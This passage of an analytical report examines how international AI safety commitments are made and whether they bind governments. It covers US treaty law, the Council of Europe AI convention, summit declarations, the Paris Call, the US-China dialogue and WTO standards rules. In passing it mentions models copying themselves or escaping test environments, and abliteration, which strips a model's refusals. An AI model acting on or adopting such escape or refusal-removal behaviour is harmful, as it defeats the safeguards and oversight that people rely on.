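"Treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law than in international law. Under the US Constitution, a treaty is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can also make binding international agreements without that vote. Americans call these executive agreements, while other countries regard them as treaties.

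| American form | Does it bind the United States internationally? | What the president needs at home | How a president can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with Senate consent | Yes | Two-thirds of the senators present | Under the treaty's exit terms; presidents have done so without a Senate vote |
| Executive agreement | Yes | A statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers | Under the agreement's exit terms |
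| Non-binding instrument | No | The president's general power over foreign affairs | At any time |

Executive agreements are far more common than Senate treaties. The State Department counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, and presidents have used the Senate process even less in recent years (Bradley, 2024, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*).

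A president who wanted a binding AI agreement would therefore not always need the votes of 67 senators. But an executive agreement still requires legal authority, and one that obliged American companies to test their models would probably need a statute to support it. A non-binding agreement does not need approval from Congress. The 2025 technology agreement with Britain was non-binding, so the Trump administration could make it and later suspend work on it without a vote in Congress, and Britain had no legal grounds to object to the suspension.

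### Does Congress find out?

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to report its executive agreements to Congress. The State Department interpreted the law to exclude non-binding texts. Bradley and two colleagues studied almost thirty years of reports and found that reporting was late and incomplete even for binding agreements, and that the reporting gap for non-binding ones was potentially large.

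Congress amended the Act in December 2022, with effect from September 2023. The secretary of state must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of agreements, with the text of each and the legal authority for it. The list must include non-binding instruments that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy. The Act also covers any non-binding instrument that the chair or senior minority member of either committee requests in writing. Agencies have 15 days to send their agreements to the State Department. The department must generally publish non-binding instruments within about four months after they take effect.

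Under the regulations, officials judge a text's significance by factors such as whether it begins an important new policy with another country, costs money, requires a change in US law, or interests Congress or the public. A technical text can qualify if it matters enough to the relationship between the countries. The April 2024 memorandum between the American and British AI institutes looks like a good candidate because it began a new kind of cooperation with a close ally and attracted wide public attention.

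Many AI texts can fall outside the Act, however. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If the NSA agreed with a foreign counterpart on how to measure a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks, the foreign affairs committees might never see the text. The State Department's regulations also exclude most texts from the regular work of the UN, the G20 and similar groups, if they are published within 30 days. The public can read those texts, but Congress does not receive the statement of legal authority that would otherwise come with them.

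The published record contains little about AI. The State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026) lists the 12 non-binding instruments that the department reported to Congress on 30 January 2026, none of which has AI in its title. Five are about sending migrants to third countries, five are about health, and the other two are a change to a crime-prevention memorandum with Guatemala and a fact sheet from talks with Australia.

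The list covers texts signed between late November and late December 2025, the same period in which the *Pax Silica Declaration* came out. The declaration may be missing because officials reported it in another month, or because they decided that it did not qualify as a public text from a multilateral meeting. One list is not enough to tell whether AI memoranda generally go unreported, and the institutes' 2024 memorandum and the 2025 agreement with Britain would belong in earlier lists.

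The answer is harder to find than it should be. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the new system and called for written procedures to help the State Department publish on time and a website that is easier to search. Reporting a promise does not make it more binding. The State Department cited the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs for every entry on its January list except any that were specially marked. Under the regulations, failing to report a text does not change its status either.

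### What a binding AI text looks like

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The EU and 11 countries from outside the organisation, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

The convention has the usual form of a treaty, with "Parties" that "shall" do things, rules on entry into force and a procedure for leaving. Its main duties are to:

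- keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and protect democratic institutions from its misuse;
- apply seven principles: human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation;
- give people whose rights an AI system seriously affects enough information to challenge its use, and a way to complain;
- identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
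- consider whether some uses need a ban or a pause.

Of the convention's duties, the one on risk is closest to what summit texts mean by AI safety. It includes monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use. But the convention has no provisions specific to frontier models, sets no level of danger at which a government must act, and does not require governments to adopt any technical standard. The detail engineers would need is in HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing risks that the Council of Europe's AI committee added in November 2024.

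#### Private companies

Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, including most AI developers, each government can either apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later. Negotiators agreed to this after the United States and some other countries resisted full coverage of the private sector.

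The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations. Norway applies the convention's principles and duties to private companies. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, without specifying them. The EU applies the principles and duties through its AI Act, so it relies on a law that it has already partly postponed. If the EU weakened the Act after the convention entered into force, the other parties could ask whether the EU was still meeting its obligations.

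#### Security, defence and research

Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It therefore leaves out many of the uses of AI that most worry other governments.

The convention also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory might therefore not be covered. A test in which a model broke into someone else's computers would be harder to exclude, since it could easily interfere with people's privacy.

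#### Follow-up

Parties must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss how to interpret the convention, make recommendations, hold public hearings and help settle disputes, but it cannot inspect laboratories or fine governments.

Each party must also have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance, with enough independence and resources to do so. This body may matter more to an ordinary citizen than the conference, which does not hear individual complaints. The European Court of Human Rights cannot enforce the convention either, because it applies a different treaty.

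### Who has joined?

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, it had 21 signatories by 23 October 2026: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. No EU country has signed separately.

At the time of the count, only the EU had ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. The EU counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more governments had ratified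 the day after the count, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

In early December 2026, the main binding treaty on AI and human rights did not yet bind anyone to its duties. China's WAICO agreement was probably in much the same position.

### What the American signature means

The Biden administration signed the convention the day it opened for signature, but the United States would have to ratify it before the main duties could apply. The president could seek the Senate's consent, or try to join by executive agreement if existing law gave enough authority.

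Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but American officials have long accepted much of it as customary law.

The interim duty requires little of Washington, which does not have to carry out the convention's principles, send reports or make any declaration about private companies. Trump did not breach the duty by revoking Biden's executive order, because governments can protect human rights from AI in many other ways. Deliberately trying to make the convention unworkable might be a breach, but another government would find that hard to prove.

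Trump could end even this duty with a short letter. The Bush administration sent such a letter in 2002 for the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which President Bill Clinton had signed. General speeches against global governance of AI are less clear than a letter, so it is safer to assume that the signature still has its limited effect.

### Is a binding text stronger?

A binding treaty may not be the strongest kind of commitment, though politicians often present it as one. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the convention's draft was so general that countries would apply it differently. The table compares two of the convention's duties with a promise in the 2024 memorandum between the American and British AI institutes.

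| Question | Convention: reliability | Convention: reporting | Institutes' memorandum: joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each party | Each party | The two institutes |
| What is the verb? | "shall take, as appropriate" | "shall provide" | "intend" |
| What must they produce? | Measures to promote reliable AI, which could include requirements on quality and security | A report on how the party applies the convention | At least one joint test of a publicly available model |
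| By when? | No date | Within two years of joining | No date |
| What follows a failure? | Legal responsibility to the other parties | Legal responsibility to the other parties | Nothing in law |

A government could meet the duty on reliability with a modest guidance document. Another party would struggle to prove a breach, because "as appropriate" leaves so much to the government's judgement. The institutes' promise has no legal force, but anyone can check whether they tested a model together. This non-binding promise is more useful to somebody who wants to know whether models are dangerous.

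The convention's duty to report, by contrast, is both binding and precise. Negotiators can achieve both when they care enough about a result and know how to describe it. They did so for reporting, but the science of AI safety testing is often too immature for governments to agree on a precise duty, so a treaty may be vague where detail would matter.

A state is legally responsible for breaking a promise only if the text is binding. A state that breaches a treaty must stop the breach and repair the harm, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. The treaty therefore still binds the country under a new president or parliament, until the country properly withdraws. Other states may respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending duties they owe to the offending state. If a government drops a non-binding promise, other states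 can respond only with steps that were already lawful, such as complaining or ending their cooperation.

Britain's asylum scheme with Rwanda shows why it matters whether an agreement is binding. The two governments began in 2022 with a memorandum that did not bind them in international law. Aceris Law explains that after the British Supreme Court held the policy unlawful, they signed a binding agreement in December 2023, which included financial obligations and duties to resettle refugees. A new British government abandoned the scheme in 2024. Rwanda then brought claims under the agreement, which it could not have done under the memorandum alone. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026) records a three-day hearing in The Hague in March 2026.

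The AI convention would give an aggrieved government less help. Its parties must seek to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so no party can take another to court without its agreement. A victim may also be hard to identify, since one country's failure to promote reliable AI rarely causes another a measurable loss. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice, although it remains responsible for earlier breaches.

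The convention's legal force is therefore likely to matter most inside the countries that ratify it. Ministers must usually bring a treaty to parliament and check whether existing laws comply, as Switzerland is doing now. After ratification, opposition parties and campaigners can point to a duty the government has accepted, and in some countries judges can take it into account. A non-binding memorandum does not usually receive that scrutiny, however precise it is.

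## What have governments promised one another, and does any of it bind them?

Governments have made their joint promises on AI safety in texts that do not have the force of treaties, except for the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement. The main non-treaty texts run from the G7's code of conduct in October 2023 to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. They differ widely in who joined and in how close they come to specifying a test that a model could fail.

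| Text | Who joined | Closest wording on standards or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU | "Advance the development of and, where appropriate, adoption of international technical standards" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" |
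| Seoul Declaration and statement on safety science, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; not China | "complementarity and interoperability" of technical methods |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 states and territories, including China; not the United States or Britain | AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy, taking into account international frameworks" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | A pillar on secure and trusted AI |
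| G7 texts from Évian, June 2026 | The G7 leaders | "safety-by-design", in a text on protecting children |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members; no signatures | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the title of a session |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November | "common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies" |

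### Hiroshima and Bletchley

The G7 leaders released the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023 and promised little on their own behalf beyond encouraging AI developers to follow it. Its eleven points ask developers to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use;
3. publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses;
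4. share information about risks and incidents with governments, researchers and other developers;
5. adopt and disclose risk management policies;
6. protect their models against theft, cyber-attack and insiders;
7. label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where that is technically feasible;
8. fund research on safety and security;
9. direct AI towards problems such as climate change and health;
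10. help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first point of the G7 code covers both developers' own testing and independent outside testing. The risks to examine include weapons, cyber-attacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under the tenth point, developers should work with standards bodies when they design their testing methods, cybersecurity policies and public reports, but a company could claim to have done this by sending one engineer to an ISO committee. The G7 also left each jurisdiction free to apply the code in its own way.

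Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, a much larger group of governments, including both China and the United States, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They committed themselves only loosely, resolving to support research on frontier AI safety and to build their "respective" national policies, collaborating "as appropriate" and recognising that their approaches might differ. They left most of the testing to developers, who they said had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

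At the same summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further. They agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test frontier models before and after release. Britain recorded the agreement in a chair's statement, which is even less formal than a declaration. Smaller groups have tended to make the more concrete promises since then, too.

### Seoul

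In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between their AI institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then issued a wider statement, which China did not sign. The ministers planned to work on thresholds and have proposals ready before the next summit. These thresholds are the levels of risk at which a frontier model would be too dangerous without safeguards. The statement governments signed at that summit nine months later contains no thresholds.

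The most exact promises made in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea published. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as were Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release;
- set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable";
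- explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit of February 2025.

Judged by the five questions, this text is well drafted. It specifies an actor, a product and a date, and anyone can check whether a framework exists. But it sets no common standard, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Two developers could have the same evidence that their models help with biological weapons, and one could stop while the other continued, without either breaking its commitment. The companies agreed to consider the views of outsiders, including their home governments, but no outsider has to approve the result.

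### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the next summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. It produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), whose title reflects how far the agenda had widened. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted 60 states and territories that signed, including China, Brazil and the EU. They agreed to work together on better coordination of international AI governance. They acknowledged the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the voluntary commitments made there, but made no new promise on testing.

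The United States and Britain refused to sign, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance wanted international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reports. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. A more detailed text might have won Britain over, but it would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign.

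A year later in New Delhi, both countries endorsed the final declaration, as did China. *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), a newsletter from the French AI safety research centre CeSIA, describes a text arranged around seven "chakras", or pillars, such as democratising access to AI resources. The participants took note of voluntary projects, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, but did not oblige anyone to use them. The United States signed even though Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, which suggests that the declaration required little of the country.

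### Évian and Geneva

The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian in June 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the one on a safer digital space for minors includes safety by design, age-appropriate AI systems, joint measures against AI-generated child abuse material and a move towards compatible national rules. These topics are more specific than "safe AI", and a standards committee could work with them. But the declaration concerns consumer products, and the leaders' discussions of frontier AI were mostly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents.

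France had also invited the heads of AI companies to lunch. SecurityWeek reports that President Emmanuel Macron called for government agencies to cooperate first on security and cybersecurity. It also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not shape the technology's future alone and called for an international forum. The G7 did not create such a forum at Évian.

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members called on standards bodies to work together on "interoperable artificial intelligence standards" that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. They also committed to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by resolution in 2025 and limited to civilian AI. Assembly resolutions can create a forum like this, but they generally only recommend action to governments.

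All 193 member states could take part in the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, researchers and civil society. One of its four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Nobody signed a declaration, and the session was not meant to approve standards. Some participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise valued the session as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

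The scientific panel attached to the dialogue may be more useful for standards. Its 40 members reported in July that methods for reliably controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities, and they plan a brief on how well different governance instruments work. They decline to recommend policies because they think that would politicise their evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless governments agree to continue it.

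### The network of AI institutes

Governments have done more practical work on testing through their AI institutes than through any summit text. Leaders meeting in Seoul proposed a network, and ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

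The members have run several joint tests. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint pilot test on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. They measured its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it gave answers that the text it was given did not support. None of these is the kind of danger that worried governments at Bletchley. The institutes wanted to see whether different teams could run the same test and get comparable results, and they learned that small differences in method can change a model's score.

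Singapore led a second exercise, in which institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They tried to get the models to help with several kinds of harm, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. The models' safeguards were on average somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also found that people had to check the work of AI graders. This matters for standards because a test that uses an unreliable automatic grader could pass an unsafe model.

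In 2025 the institutes moved on to testing AI agents. One group studied fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another studied cyber-attacks. They again treated the exercise as research on testing methods rather than an assessment of particular models. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps, use outside tools, and can behave differently when given the same task twice.

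Unlike a standards body, the network has no procedure for turning such lessons into requirements and voting on them. It also does not certify models or set pass marks. The institutes could draft a standard, but they are a closed group, so an ISO/IEC committee or another open body would have to put the draft to the usual ballots.

The network's main advantage is speed. It also has access that most committee members lack, because several of its institutes test models before release. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings discussion widely agreed that independent evaluators outside the government institutes are also needed, as is more data on how AI systems behave in real use. Participants recognised that such data is hard to collect in time to be useful.

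### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company chiefs and researchers, many of them by video. They produced the fullest joint text on frontier models so far. It goes by three slightly different names, including "Paris Call" on the French presidency's page, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and "Paris Declaration" in the Dutch version, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

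The published lists of signatories differ too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day's Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also has Sakana AI of Japan and four civil society signatories. The declaration is open to further endorsements, so the count of nine states, as of 10 November, may rise.

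The wording of the Paris Call differs slightly between versions. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out verification. The signatories did not need to settle which text was authentic, as treaty negotiators would have, because they created no legal duties between states and because companies, which cannot join a treaty, signed alongside governments.

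The signatories list earlier efforts they want to build on, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments, a UN Security Council meeting in September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The last is apparently the 21 September appeal by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted at the time that France had not signed it.

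The main commitments use verbs of very different strength.

| Who acts | Verb | What they promise | Date or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | None |
| All signatories | "agree to publish" | Non-sensitive test findings in a standardised format | None; they have yet to define the format |
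| All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance with" | Safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on each authority |
| Governments | "recognize the need to ensure" | Laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | None |
| Governments | "commit to offer" | Secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | No date, but outsiders can check |
| Developers | "commit to disclose" | Models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
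| Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | Evaluation by qualified independent testers | "consistent with existing practices" |
| Developers | "commit to implement" | Ways to shut down models within their control | None |
| All signatories | "recognize the value of" | Agreed classes of incident and timely warnings | None |

#### Evaluation and standards

The common framework is the part closest to international standards. The signatories want it to cover loss of control over a model and misuse, especially in cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not choose a standards body, and the only organisation they name is the network of institutes. The network could do much of the technical work, and the American institute belongs to it even though the United States did not sign. The signatories say only that a shared repository "could" hold red-teaming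 methods, benchmarks and stress-test results, so they would not break the promise if they left it almost empty.

The strongest phrase in the text is "strict compliance" with "rigorous safety standards", but its effect depends entirely on national authorities. France, Finland and the Netherlands are in the EU, where the AI Act already applies to the most capable models. Britain has no general law on such models, so the clause adds little there until a British authority sets or recognises a standard. The signatories also do not promise that authorities in different countries will choose the same standard.

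#### What governments and developers take on

The developers' clearest promise is about shutdown. It covers training and internal use, when a model may be dangerous before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The Council of Europe convention largely leaves out these activities. The promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, which the developer cannot switch off. The developers merely "acknowledge" the related risk of abliteration, a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

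The developers qualified their commitment to outside testing more carefully. They promised to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one institute test its models for a few days could keep this promise without changing anything.

Governments promised less than the companies did. Their best promise is that whistleblowers should be able to report systemic risks on reasonable grounds without fear of retaliation. Many countries would need new laws to keep it, and outsiders could check whether a reporting channel exists. Governments only recognise a need to address responsibility for damage. All the signatories agree to cooperate on incidents only as far as exploring whether a mechanism for doing so would help.

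#### What is missing

The Paris Call contains no thresholds, deadline, budget or secretariat, and no date for reviewing progress. In Seoul, the companies had at least promised to set their own thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model that crossed them. When they signed the Paris Call, they neither withdrew those promises nor turned them into common limits.

CeSIA, the group that had criticised the New Delhi declaration, made a similar complaint about this one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports CeSIA's view that the text is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The criticism of the wording is hard to dispute. Two other safety groups, Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the French group SaferAI, still thought the text worth supporting and signed it. Signing a weak text can be reasonable if it commits governments to continue the work.

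The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Macron wrote that day that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the discussions. Google and Meta had accepted the more precise company commitments in Seoul, so their absence leaves a large gap in any common framework for testing.

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That would bring the United States and China into the discussion, though both could insist on weaker wording.

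### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China matter more to frontier AI than all the signatories of the Paris Call together. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The two countries' first official step on AI under Trump came through trade diplomacy.

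Trump and Xi discussed AI at their May 2026 summit, and officials then planned talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China's commerce ministry later described the talks as a first AI dialogue, held during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, which ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

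The United States and China published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What happened | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
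| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are small. Both names should cover all AI, although an unfamiliar reader might think the American channel was only for AI smarter than people. The different dates could matter a little, since a meeting in October would satisfy the American text but not the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the American one.

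The shared omissions are more serious. Neither government defined an incident, which might include a model escaping from its test environment or a criminal using an AI system to attack a hospital abroad. Neither text mentions standards or testing. There is no public joint document, so a lawyer would have even less evidence of a binding agreement than the signed minutes provided in the case between Qatar and Bahrain. Separate statements can in principle record a binding agreement, but a plan to talk and set up a channel, with no terms for using it, is unlikely to be one.

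Commentators have compared the channel to the nuclear hotline. The 1963 memorandum between Washington and Moscow that set up that line had an annex specifying the cable route and the teleprinters at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements do not explain who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Some details may exist in private, but a company that discovered an incident would also need to know whom to tell.

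Bessent gave a broader account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he expected it to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight. Standards would apply to the assessments before deployment. Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He saw an idea that had become American policy as an obstacle.

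It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) had advertised a discussion on 23 November about how the two governments were taking the dialogue forward. Trump and Xi did meet on 19 November, around the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and Caixin reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Neither government is known to have released a result from the planned round, such as an agreed definition of an incident or a list of contacts.

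The link to trade talks makes the dialogue easier to hold, because the officials concerned already meet regularly and the American side can raise AI without creating a new institution that Congress or the president might dislike. But a quarrel with China about tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks, just as unrelated trade disputes led the United States to suspend its technology agreement with Britain, a close ally. Neither September text contains a promise to keep the incident channel open if the talks stop.

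## How do voluntary technical standards become legal duties?

A voluntary technical standard becomes a legal duty only if a government writes it into a regulation, a customer puts it in a contract, or a judge uses it to decide how a careful company would have behaved. Governments that will not sign a binding treaty on AI safety could therefore still end up with common binding rules if they agree on a standard and each make it binding under their own laws.

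### Trade law

The rule with the widest reach is Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds all 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the text in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a standard gains force in these steps:

1. An international body adopts a standard, or is about to finish one.
2. A government decides to regulate the same product. Article 2.4 does not oblige it to do so.
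3. The government must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its regulation, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.
4. Companies that sell in that country must obey the regulation and so, indirectly, the standard.
5. If the government ignored the standard, another WTO member can bring a case against it.

If a government's regulation follows an international standard, WTO judges will presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A similar rule covers how governments check products, so an international standard for testing AI systems could matter as much as one for building them.

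The leading case is *EC–Sardines* (2002), in which Peru challenged an EU regulation that allowed only one species of tinned fish to be sold as "sardines". Peru exported a Pacific species, which it could not sell in the EU under that name. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, allowed other species to be called sardines if the name also included a country, a region or the species. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, holding that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts and that Article 2.4 applies even to regulations older than the WTO. The EU changed its rule the following year.

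The judges also put the burden of proof on the country that complains. Peru had to show that the Codex standard would serve the EU's aims, such as protecting consumers, and it succeeded. A country that challenged the AI Act for being stricter than an ISO standard would have to show that the ISO standard protects health, safety and fundamental rights to the level the EU wants. Such a case would be hard to win today because there are so few international standards on testing models.

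#### What counts as an international standard

In a 2000 decision, the WTO committee that oversees the agreement set out the six principles for international standards that the State Department defended in its 2024 strategy, including openness. Governments have written these principles into other trade deals. Law Insider's *Common use of International Standards Clause in Contracts*, an entry in a database of legal texts, counts 26 documents with a clause that makes the committee's decision the test of whether an international standard exists.

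The Appellate Body relied on the same decision in *US–Tuna II* (2012). The United States restricted the use of "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, and Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement to which both countries belonged. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because the body that set the definition was not open to every WTO member. Other countries could join the agreement only by invitation, and all existing members had to consent. The network of AI institutes would fail the same test because it is also closed.

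The judges in *Tuna* also treated the labelling rules as compulsory, even though American shops could sell tuna without any label, because a seller had no other lawful way to call its tuna dolphin-safe. If a government created a voluntary "safe AI" label and banned all other claims of safety, Article 2.4 might apply to the label's criteria.

#### Exceptions and doubts

The agreement lists national security and the protection of human health or safety among its legitimate aims, and a government may choose how much protection it wants. A government can therefore depart from an international AI standard that is too weak for its purposes, although it may have to defend that choice in a dispute.

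Whether the agreement covers AI models at all is more doubtful, because it applies to goods and its definitions exclude services. AI software inside a car or a medical scanner is part of a good. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's separate agreement on services has a much weaker rule. Under that rule, judges take international standards into account when they assess some kinds of domestic regulation, but governments have no general duty to base their regulations on those standards. No WTO ruling settles which agreement covers an AI model. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the committee on technical barriers in 2021, which suggests it thought the goods rules applied to at least part of the Act.

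Enforcement is also weaker than it was when Peru won its case. The Appellate Body, which now has no members, has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses the first ruling can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. The EU, China, Japan and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined.

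Article 2.4 is therefore most useful for AI in physical products, and for governments that already want to regulate. Most diplomatic promises on AI safety concern frontier models, which companies mainly supply online, and American policy is to avoid new rules for these models.

### The European route

EU lawmakers use standards more deliberately. They put general requirements in a law and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The steps are:

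1. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers pass the law. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
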